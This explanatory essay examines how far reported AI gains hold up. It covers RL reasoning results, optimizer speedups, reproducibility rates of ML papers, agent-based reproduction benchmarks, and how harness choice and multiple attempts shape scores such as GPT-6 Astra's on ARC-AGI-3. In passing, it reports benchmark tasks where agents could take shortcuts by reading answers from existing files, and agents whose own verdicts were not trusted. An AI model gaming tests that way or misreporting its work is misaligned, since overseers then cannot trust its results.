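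The problem came back when researchers began using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small open-weight models 20 times each on mathematics tests. One of the tests, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, taken from an American school competition, and another, AMC'23, has only 40.

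The paper reports a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 points. The upper end looks more like the gap between the best and worst runs, since the standard-error formula allows at most 9.1 points for 30 questions. The ten-run averages later in the paper mostly have standard deviations of 3 to 8 points on AIME'24. Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, two single runs of the same model will differ by more than 7 points about a third of the time, and many papers had announced gains of about that size.

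Hardware also mattered. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, AIME'24 scores shifted by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Part of this is probably noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages would differ by 4 or 5 points by chance. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, moved scores by up to 15 points.

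They then re-tested published models on one type of graphics card with one evaluation program, using the best sampling settings for each model and averaging ten runs on the smallest tests. The upper part of the table below covers models built from R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's much larger R1. The lower part covers models built from Qwen2.5-7B by supervised fine-tuning, which here means training on worked solutions from larger models.

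| Model | Further training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Starting point | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS (three versions) | Reinforcement learning | 28.9–31.3 | 21.3–24.7 |
| II-Thought | Reinforcement learning | 32.0 | 24.0 |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 |
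| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | Reference model | 12.3 | 7.3 |
| OpenThinker | Supervised fine-tuning | 30.5 | 26.0 |
| OpenThinker2 | Supervised fine-tuning | 53.0 | 41.0 |

Open-RS was reported to gain 10–15%, but in the re-test its three versions gained between 0.2 and 2.6 points on AIME'24, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. They also conclude, from smaller gains on the newer AIME'25, that several of the others had overfitted to AIME'24.

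Gains that are not statistically significant can still be real. STILL-3 gained 6.0 points on AIME'24, which is about 2.6 standard errors counting only the noise between runs, so the gain is probably real for those 30 questions. Its gain on AIME'25 was only 1.7 points. The five reinforcement-learning projects in the table, counting Open-RS once, gained an average of 5.3 points on AIME'24 and 3.3 on AIME'25. The typical gain was therefore small and partly specific to the test, but probably not zero.

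Supervised fine-tuning held up much better. OpenThinker2 beat the reference model by about 41 points on AIME'24 and 34 on AIME'25, far more than noise could plausibly explain. But it scored below the original OpenThinker on three other benchmarks, which suggests some fitting to particular tests.

The choice of baseline could also determine whether a method showed a gain. A reinforcement-learning method called Oat-Zero raised the raw version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 51.7% to 73.5% on MATH500, a 500-question test. But the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions, which is also a reasonable baseline, scored 74.7%, about a point higher than Oat-Zero.

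These results are at most weak evidence against the value of reinforcement learning for frontier models. DeepSeek had used it to train R1, and R1-Distill had already gained some of the benefit. The re-test measured how much small projects could add to that.

### Faster training, and how much faster

During pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, an optimizer turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters. AdamW has long been the standard choice, but a series of papers have claimed that other optimizers reach the same result 1.4 to 2 times as fast. If true, these claims would matter a great deal to anyone forecasting what a given amount of computing power can achieve.

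Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten rivals on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they varied one setting at a time for each optimizer, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss (the model's error in predicting text), and repeated this until no change did. For the largest models, they extrapolated the best settings from the smaller ones, because a full search would have taken too much computing. They defined speedup as the amount of training text AdamW would need to match a rival's final loss, divided by the amount the rival used.

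No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each number separately. Their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.3–1.4 times on the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A claim of "twice as fast" means 100% more speed, so a measured gain of 40% would mean a comparison discount of 60%, and a gain of 10% would mean a discount of 90%. At the largest size, the extra speed also didn't produce a better model on standard benchmarks, where the Muon model averaged 67.0% and the AdamW model 67.2%.

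Much of the difference between the claimed and re-tested speedups came from AdamW's learning rate. Many of the papers had taken it from the published recipe for GPT-3, and tuning it alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. A badly chosen baseline learning rate could therefore account for an entire claimed speedup of 2 times. The SOAP paper, which tuned AdamW separately, claimed a speedup of only 1.4 times, closer to the re-tested figure than the other claims were.

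The decline with model size is less certain, because a re-run can also be unfair to the new method. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, worked out how each optimizer's settings should change as a network grows. With those rules, Muon, SOAP and a third matrix method stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly vanished. Small mistakes in the settings matter because loss falls so slowly with computing power that, by their estimate, a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the computing power needed. Wen and colleagues checked their extrapolated settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but they describe doing so only for AdamW.

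Missing materials can also lower a re-run's results. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports attempts to reproduce five methods for making language models more truthful. Three followed the published trend, and none matched its published results in full. For one of them, the researchers had to replace reward models that its developers hadn't released and a grading model that was no longer available. These replacements may have caused some of the shortfall.

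In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), several members of the original optimizer team again found that ordinary Muon was only about 10% faster at 1.2 billion parameters. A modified version that holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant was 20–30% faster, and its lead grew with longer training. They also report a win over AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but they chose the settings for both optimizers by hand, a practice the 2025 paper had criticised.

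Results from larger models are more favourable still. The 2025 paper's scaling law predicted that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models of 8 to 72 billion parameters on trillions of words or word fragments, and both SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW. The advantage was clearest when each training step processed a very large batch of text, a setting in which AdamW performs worse. To make the comparison fair, they matched the size of the optimizers' updates, which is a weaker guarantee of fairness than searching for the best settings for each one separately. Even so, a forecaster who had extended the shrinking speedup to larger models would probably have been too pessimistic.

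Even with careful tuning, the winner can depend on whether methods are given equal data or equal training time. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, trained very small models with five seeds each. Given the same data, Muon reached a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 paired runs. Given the same training time, Muon still won on images, but AdamW was 3–7% ahead on language because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time. That overhead is specific to the code they used. Wen and colleagues compared optimizers by the amount of training text partly because better code can cut the overhead to under 10%.

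Akhtar and colleagues also estimated how each optimizer's results improve as more settings are tried, using 23 candidate settings per optimizer. With one setting picked at random, Muon's result was on average 13.7% worse than the best of its 23, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With ten settings, the shortfalls were 0.7% and 0.1%. A well-funded laboratory can ignore that difference, but a small team that has the compute for only one run might reasonably stay with AdamW.

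### Why the field advanced anyway

A field can improve as much as AI has even if many of its reported gains disappear, because developers can keep the methods that work and drop the rest. Suppose researchers publish 20 methods, each with a claimed gain of 10%, and only two of them work. A careful re-evaluation will find an average comparison discount of 90%, but a company that tests all 20 and keeps the two good ones will still gain 21%, if the gains multiply. A forecaster who multiplied all 20 claims would expect a 6.7-fold improvement, which is far too high. One who cut the company's measured gain of 21% by 90% would expect too little.

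A method that other people adopt has passed a test beyond its original paper. Adopters run it with their own code, against a baseline they have their own reasons to tune well, and often at a larger scale. For most of the period when papers were announcing twofold speedups, developers of large models kept using AdamW. In effect they were already discounting those claims heavily, and the equal-tuning studies suggest they were right about most of AdamW's rivals. Muon was an exception. Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, was trained with a variant of it in 2025. This doesn't measure Muon's speedup, but it is good evidence that the speedup was not just a product of small experiments.

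Adoption is weaker evidence when it takes no effort. The researchers who copied AdamW's learning rate from GPT-3 did so even though it was a poor choice for their models. Methods can also go unadopted for reasons unrelated to their merit. Khona and colleagues say that computational demands and numerical instability had limited the use of Muon and SOAP at scale, and they had to change SOAP's algorithm before it would train reliably with large batches.

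Better tuning is also progress in its own right. When Melis and colleagues tuned the LSTM properly, the record improved, and everyone who trains a small model with a better AdamW learning rate gets the extra speed. The equal-tuning studies take credit away from particular inventions, but they leave the best result where it was or raise it. They justify a large discount on an untested method's claimed lead, often more than half, and no discount at all on the performance the field has already reached. (Estimates of how fast algorithms improve need separate treatment, since some of them rest on the same papers.)

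A forecaster who waits for re-evaluations to agree may wait too long. Muon appeared in 2024 and Kimi K2's developers trained their model with it in 2025, but researchers were still publishing conflicting estimates of its speedup in 2026.

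## How often machine-learning results can be reproduced

The equal-tuning studies covered only methods that someone had managed to rerun. Estimates of how often this is possible for recent conference papers range from under 10% to about 70%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each study counted as a failure.

### Rerunning, rebuilding and changing the conditions

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways of reproducing a result from the same data: rerunning the original code, rebuilding the method from the paper alone, and checking whether the result holds under other reasonable choices of analysis. They use "replicability" only for similar studies on new data.

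Suppose a paper claims that a new training method raises a small model's score on test Y from 70% to 76%. If the released code crashes, the release is incomplete or out of date, which is almost no evidence about the 76%. If the code runs and gives 71%, the claim is more doubtful, although a different seed or software version could explain the gap. If it gives 76%, the number did come from that code, but the code may contain a mistake that any rerun will repeat.

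A method rebuilt from the paper's description is unlikely to contain the same mistake as the original code, so reproducing the result this way is stronger evidence than rerunning that code. A failed attempt is harder to interpret because the paper may have omitted a necessary detail, the person rebuilding the method may have made a mistake, or the gain may have come from something in the code that the paper doesn't mention.

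Repeating an experiment under different conditions tests its conclusion more than the reported number. If the gain disappears on other data, or when the baseline gets equal tuning, the 76% may still be a correct measurement of something less useful than it appeared in the paper.

Data leakage shows why a successful rerun isn't enough. Leakage happens when information that a model wouldn't have in real use gets into its training, as when scans of one patient appear in both the training and the test data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 reviews of errors from 17 fields that use machine learning. The reviews covered 329 affected papers, and every review had found leakage. Rerunning the code for those papers would probably have confirmed many of the inflated scores. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound.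 It isn't a rate, because nobody knows how many sound papers the same fields produced. (Leaked benchmark questions in language models are a related problem.)

### What people have managed to reproduce

For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at their authors' code. He succeeded with 162, or 64% (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, *RECLAIM*, 2026). The other 93 papers weren't necessarily wrong, since he would also have failed with a correct paper that left out a crucial setting.

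In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility programme with three parts: a policy on submitting code, a checklist for authors, and a public challenge to reproduce papers (Pineau and co-authors, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, 2020). The challenge still runs every year, and the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers.

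Most authors now release code. Salunkhe and colleagues used a language model to classify 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025:

| What the authors released | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 33% |
| Code, but no weights | 44% |
| No code, though the data are public | 13% |
| Materials that outsiders can't get | 5% |
| Not applicable (no experiments) | 5% |

Code released with machine-learning papers is often incomplete. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had a language model audit 100 randomly chosen papers with experiments. The model found code for 87 of them, but it could find the code behind every traced result in only 8. It also reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or differences between what a paper described and what its code did. Eleven researchers checked 120 of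 these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect.

The most useful recent measurement for a forecaster comes from *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026). It covers 36 papers with accessible code that ICML, another large machine-learning conference, selected as "spotlights" in 2026. Five people, working separately and with help from coding agents, tried to reproduce 1,463 results from these papers. They matched the published number for 70.3% of the results. Another 12.5% ran but gave a different number, 12.7% couldn't be run because of missing files or broken code, and 4.4% needed too much computing power or restricted access. Of the results that could be run, 85% matched.

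Wang and colleagues counted a result as a mismatch even when the reruns did better than the paper, so that 15% is not a rate of exaggeration. Their test was also lenient towards noisy results. It accepted a published number within about three standard deviations of the average of the five reruns, or within 1% of that average if that range was wider. For almost a third of the matching results, the highest and lowest reruns differed by more than 10% of the published score. The study tested only each paper's own method, not the baselines. Its figures therefore bear on the level discount, and a paper could pass on every result even if it had compared its method with a badly tuned rival.

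Failed reproducibility checks often have innocent explanations. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, used an AI agent to check 133 tables and figures in 36 papers before publication. The check failed for 85 of the tables and figures, but 68 of those failures needed no follow-up with authors, according to the agent. Authors may have said in advance, for instance, that their data are private or that the full experiment takes too long to repeat. After human review, the organisers raised 20 issues about ten papers. They closed all 20 after the authors replied or revised their materials, although some of the results were never fully reproduced.

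### What an AI agent's failure shows

Reproducing papers by hand is slow, so many of the newest reproduction rates come from AI agents. These rates depend on the agent's skill as well as the quality of the papers. For example, RECLAIM, a benchmark by Salunkhe and colleagues, contains 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with one result from each chosen in advance for the agent to reproduce. The result usually comes from the cheapest experiment that supports the paper's main claim. For a paper on adapting a model that links images and text, the target was 79.42% accuracy on the EuroSAT test.

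Four agents each tried to reproduce every paper once. Each agent got the paper, anything else its authors had released, and up to 96 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the logs and outputs, and accepted an agent's own verdict only if the evidence supported it.

| Tier | What the agent had to do | Best agent | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
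| Run | Run or evaluate the released model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Retrain | Train the model with the released code | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Reimplement | Write the code from the paper | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 of 33 (15%) |

The failures in the table are weak evidence that most NeurIPS papers are unreliable. The agents failed on most papers even in the Run tier, where Salunkhe and colleagues had verified that the necessary materials were available. They also gave up early, using an average of 29% of their budget in failed attempts. On the papers with the largest budgets, the agents used 6.2% of their computing time and succeeded once in 48 attempts.

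According to the transcripts, 63 of the 400 attempts went wrong because the agent rebuilt the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 46 it ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong released file. The only attempts that could count against the papers are the 76 in which the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment and got a number outside the allowed range. Nobody repeated the experiments by hand, so even these mismatches may have come from an agent's error or ordinary variation between seeds and machines.

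The four agents weren't the strongest available, either. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost. Wang and colleagues tested three Claude models and Gemini 3.8 Flash on the 1,029 results that people had already reproduced. The agents succeeded 76.4% of the time on average when they worked from the released code, and 92.6% when another agent had first repaired the code and written instructions. Since these results were known to be reproducible, almost all the remaining failures must have come from the agents or the state of the code they were given. The 76.4% isn't directly comparable with RECLAIM's 41%, because RECLAIM may include papers that nobody could reproduce.

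The measured reproduction rate can change greatly even when the papers stay the same, as results on CORE-Bench show. In the benchmark's hardest version, an agent gets a paper's code, data and introductory notes, and must run the code and answer questions about the results. When the benchmark was new, the best accuracy was around 20%. Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, from December 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark's standard harness and 78% in another. After the team corrected grading errors and removed one impossible task, the score was 95%.

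Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found that 20 tasks in the old version of the benchmark allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file that was already there. They built a corrected version with 39 tasks. Scores stayed high without the shortcuts, with the top agent at 100% and the next four at 97.4%. Agents also scored close to the maximum on 19 tasks drawn mostly from other fields, such as engineering and physics.

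This is strong evidence that agents can now rerun well-organised code, but weak evidence about how reliable papers are. CORE-Bench draws on projects that were already likely to be reproducible, as Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*. The benchmark's developers also excluded code that took more than 45 minutes to run and asked for only some of each paper's results.

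Rebuilding a method is harder. PaperBench asks agents to recreate 20 ICML 2024 papers without the original code and gives partial credit against a detailed marking scheme. The closest recent evidence on stronger agents comes from different tasks. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained a 27-billion-parameter agent to replicate papers, and it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on tasks it hadn't trained on. That such a small model could overtake them suggests that at least some of the failures of general-purpose agents come from a lack of skill that training can supply.

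A failed reproduction should lower a forecaster's confidence more when the person or agent attempting it usually succeeds with sound results. Suppose that 85% of claims are sound and that a reproducer wrongly confirms 5% of the unsound ones. If the reproducer succeeds with only 40% of sound claims, a failure lowers the probability that a claim is sound from 85% to 78%. If it succeeds with 95% of them, a failure lowers that probability to 23%. A failure by a typical RECLAIM agent is therefore weak evidence against a claim, but a failure by a very capable agent with working code and enough computing time deserves attention.

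### When agents report that a claim is false

In the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, held from 15 July to 2 August 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to try to reproduce papers accepted to ICML. Abid reports the results in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. Participants published 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims extracted from them. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. The judge found at least one falsified or contested claim in 23% of the papers.

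Salunkhe and colleagues say the organisers rechecked every reported falsification and found that some were wrong. Dong and colleagues mention one that the organisers withdrew because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. Other problems were real, including a flawed theorem about robustness and a loss function in the code that differed from the one in the theory. Authors confirmed several findings and began correcting their papers. The 23% is still the automated judge's figure, so forecasters shouldn't treat it as the share of papers with a confirmed error.

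Different teams also reached conflicting results on 242 papers. A user commenting on a post by ProCreations, who came second in the challenge, explained how one of these conflicts arose. ProCreations had tested a mathematical claim at the end of the range it covered and found it false, while another entrant had tested points inside the range and found it true. The judge accepted both because it graded each logbook on its own evidence. By the same commenter's count, ProCreations had 352 logbooks in the ranking, or more than 18 for each day of the challenge, which leaves little time for checking any one paper.

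Budgets were also small. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered the first 750 participants $20 of computing credit each, enough for about ten hours on an H100 at the price RECLAIM assumes. Some entrants ran very small stand-ins for the original experiments. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena tested a paper about how training can produce deceptive behaviour, partly by giving a commercial model five maths problems, and labelled the attempt "toy-scale". Others ran no experiments. One *Falsification logbook* rejects six claims using only arithmetic on the paper's own tables, which show a drop of 35% where the paper states 45%. If the arithmetic is right, the paper misdescribes its results, which may still be sound.

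A harsher figure from the same conference has circulated more widely than it deserves. SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, examined all 168 papers that ICML 2026 had selected for talks. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, SAI completed 105 reproductions. It reproduced more than 40% of the paper's claims in 34 of them, and more than 80% in only 8. The article presents this as over nine in ten top papers failing verification, but its list of causes mixes results that didn't match with missing files, broken dependencies and public models that have since gone offline. Wang and colleagues kept those categories apart, and found that about half of the obstacles and mismatches combined in the ICML papers they studied came from something other than a wrong number.

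According to the article, the median cost of fully reproducing one of these papers is also high, at about $8,900, and 17 papers would cost more than $100,000 each. The average RECLAIM attempt cost $12. Cheap attempts can find real errors, especially in proofs and tables, but their failures are weak evidence about whether results that needed thousands of dollars of computing can be reproduced.

### From papers to frontier models

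These rates can't be used directly as discounts because they give only the share of results that failed some check. A level discount also depends on how far off the failed results were, and in which direction. For example, if every one of the 15% of runnable results that Wang and colleagues couldn't match was five points too high, the average overstatement across all runnable results would be only 0.75 points. A forecaster looking at a particular paper should care more about whether anyone has matched its number than about the average for its conference.

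The rates also come from academic papers, many of which describe small experiments that an outsider can repeat from the start. Outsiders have neither the training data nor the code for X, the invented frontier model, and few could afford to use them. They can't rerun or rebuild the training, but they can usually send X the questions from test Y and compare its score with the announced 80%. Because the developer keeps the model running, this avoids many of the obstacles that stopped people and agents from reproducing papers. Epoch AI's runs on GPQA were checks of this kind, and most went well.

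Outside testing can't resolve every doubt about a model's headline score. If the answers were in the model's training data, an outside test on the same questions will reproduce the inflated score, just as rerunning a paper's code reproduces its data leakage. If outsiders get 74% where the developer got 80%, the developer's claim may be exaggerated, or the outsiders may have tested the same model in a weaker harness.

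## One model, several scores: harness, compute and number of attempts

A weaker harness can lower a model's score by far more than six points. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds and runs reasoning benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the same unpublished puzzle games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in one harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% in the other, at a cost of $18,817.

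### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The small two-dimensional games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions it needs with a human baseline, which is the median among people who completed the same level. The baseline excludes people who got stuck, so 100% is well above what a typical person achieves. OpenAI estimates from game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the benchmark's public games.

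The two harnesses differ in what they keep between Astra's moves. The model reasons privately before each move. The standard harness then discards that reasoning and keeps a record of past moves, along with any notes the model wrote. According to OpenAI, which studied this harness in July, the harness also drops the oldest part of the record once the total passes 175,000 characters. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's memory features. It keeps the private reasoning from move to move and summarises older material when the record gets too long, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

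ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
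| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

A bigger budget can't explain the adapter's higher scores, because its run cost less at every effort level. Luck can't explain them either, because the two best scores are 37 points apart. Although ARC Prize runs each test only once, the standard error of the 62.7% score is at most 6.5 points, because the unpublished set has 55 games, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

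Even with its reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than its best result in the standard harness. It presumably had little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the gain probably came from how the adapter handles the record of play. In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but perhaps a model that can't reason privately does more of its reasoning in its visible notes, which the standard harness keeps.

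### The 92-point lead

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, set Astra's score of 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. Astra had used the adapter and Sol the standard harness. A footnote described Astra's harness, but others repeated the comparison without it. The technology site TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage gave the two scores with no caveat.

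In the standard harness, Astra's lead was 54.9 points, not 92.1. About 60% of the reported lead remained, so the comparison discount was about 40%. The models can also be compared in the adapter, though less exactly. Hacker News user intenex quoted an estimate, from a note in OpenAI's scorecard, that Sol would score around 30% with Astra's harness. That would make the lead about 70 points and the comparison discount about 24%.

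| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Most of the 92-point gain from Sol in the standard harness to Astra in the adapter came from the better model, whichever change is counted first. Replacing Sol with Astra adds 55 points in the standard harness and about 70 in the adapter, while changing the harness adds about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. TNW's headline therefore overstates the harness's role by crediting it, instead of the model, for the 99.9%. The exact split is uncertain because Sol's 30% in the adapter is a rough estimate and Astra's 99.9% is almost the maximum score.

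That ceiling also hides later progress. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness. It gained 7.6 points over GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness but only 0.1 in the adapter.

The choice of harness affects which company is ahead. Faisal gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 the lead in the standard harness, with 81.2%. But ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores by model, shows Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably from an adapter, behind GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%. The list doesn't label the harness and puts Sol's 7.78% in the same ARC-AGI-3 column as GPT-6's 99.95%, so a forecaster who copies the column into a chart will repeat the launch comparison's mistake.

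### When the independent score is too low

Before July 2026, the low scores of OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-3 looked like a real weakness. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces to see how the two models had reached their scores. When Sol scored 7.8%, The Algorithmic Bridge's commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the figure "scandalous".

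OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers a different explanation. OpenAI's researchers saw in Sol's attempts that it had to work out the game again on every move, because the harness had discarded its earlier reasoning. They turned on retained reasoning and compaction, two settings already used in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. With its earlier thoughts available, Sol spent less time thinking before each move and stuck to plans better.

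OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted the argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or filled with knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that every customer can use. He concedes that different settings for different companies may create "a potential parity issue", but accepts this if testers report the settings and the cost.

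When Astra came out, ARC Prize published both results and argued that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide what to write down as part of the test. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its provider designed for it.

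The adapter score is the better guide to what customers can get from Astra, since any developer can turn on the same features. A forecaster who had seen only the standard score of 62.7% would have needed to add about 37 points, a level discount of −37. For Sol on the public games, the right discount would have been −25. An independent tester has no product to sell, but its setup can still produce a score far below what a model can achieve.

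A shared interface may not be neutral either. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. ARC Prize also rewrote its default prompt around the release of Claude Opus 4.8 to invite models to carry context forward. Its testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, yet all 12 Astra runs in the table cost more. Two scores from the "standard harness" may therefore come from different prompts and budgets.

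OpenAI's correction led to another doubtful comparison, a headline in The Decoder that has Sol beating Claude Opus 5, based on scores of 38.3% and 30.2%. Sol's score is from the public games, while ARC Prize's official score for Opus 5 is from the unpublished ones. If OpenAI's later estimate of about 30% for Sol refers to the unpublished games, the two models were roughly level. Opus 5 might also do better with a different harness, since TNW reports that NVIDIA built one in which it cleared every level.

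Special-purpose harnesses can help modest models score well. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system built on a compressed open-weight model, running offline on one graphics card for nine hours. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules with short batches of actions. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, which remain available when the model's working memory fills up. The system scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. Competition entries face different limits from ARC Prize's own tests, so this doesn't show that the model outperforms Astra, which scored 62.7%. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices, including some further training, so forecasters can't attribute all of it to the harness.

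ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. The test is good evidence of what Astra can do when it can run code, but weak evidence that it plays better than people.

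### Several attempts at each question

Two testers using the same harness can still get different scores if they allow different numbers of attempts. Pass@k, also called best-of-k, counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. With majority voting, the model answers several times and submits its most common answer.

Suppose model X takes a test of 100 maths questions. On each attempt, it has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 easy questions, a 60% chance on each of 30 medium ones and a 20% chance on each of 20 hard ones. Attempts are independent, and every wrong attempt at a question gives the same answer.

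| Scoring rule | Easy (50) | Medium (30) | Hard (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 45.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 67.0 |
| Majority of five | 49.6 | 20.5 | 1.2 | 71.2 |
| Best of five | 50.0 | 29.7 | 13.4 | 93.1 |

Voting raises X's accuracy on questions it usually gets right but lowers it on hard ones, where a wrong answer usually wins the vote. With very many attempts, X would approach 80% with voting and 100% with best-of-k. If the wrong answers varied, voting would do better, because a correct answer could win with less than half the votes.

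Anyone can use voting, because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. A best-of-k score reflects practical ability only if something, such as a program's tests or a proof checker, can pick out the successful attempt. Users can't achieve the 93% in the table on questions whose answers nobody can check.

OpenAI published one-attempt and four-attempt scores for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on a single attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Astra led by 32.1 percentage points on one attempt and 30.5 on four. If OpenAI had compared Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's one-attempt score, the lead would have been 43.3 points. The comparison discount would then have been 26% to match the one-attempt lead, or 30% to match the four-attempt lead.

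These results also show that the formula for independent attempts can be badly wrong. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved about 96% of them within four attempts. It actually solved 68.7%, because it kept failing on many of the same tasks. A forecaster can't reliably calculate a single-attempt score from a best-of-k score without results for each task.

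Mixed scoring rules have caused several disputes. In December 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on the MMLU exam, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Google had sampled 32 answers to each question from Gemini and used the most common one if enough of them agreed, while GPT-4 had given one answer after seeing five example questions. Google's technical report also compared the models under matching rules. Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% when both had 32 samples, but GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% when both saw five examples and gave one answer. The comparison discount on Gemini's 3.6-point lead was 25% under the 32-sample rule and 175% under the single-answer rule.

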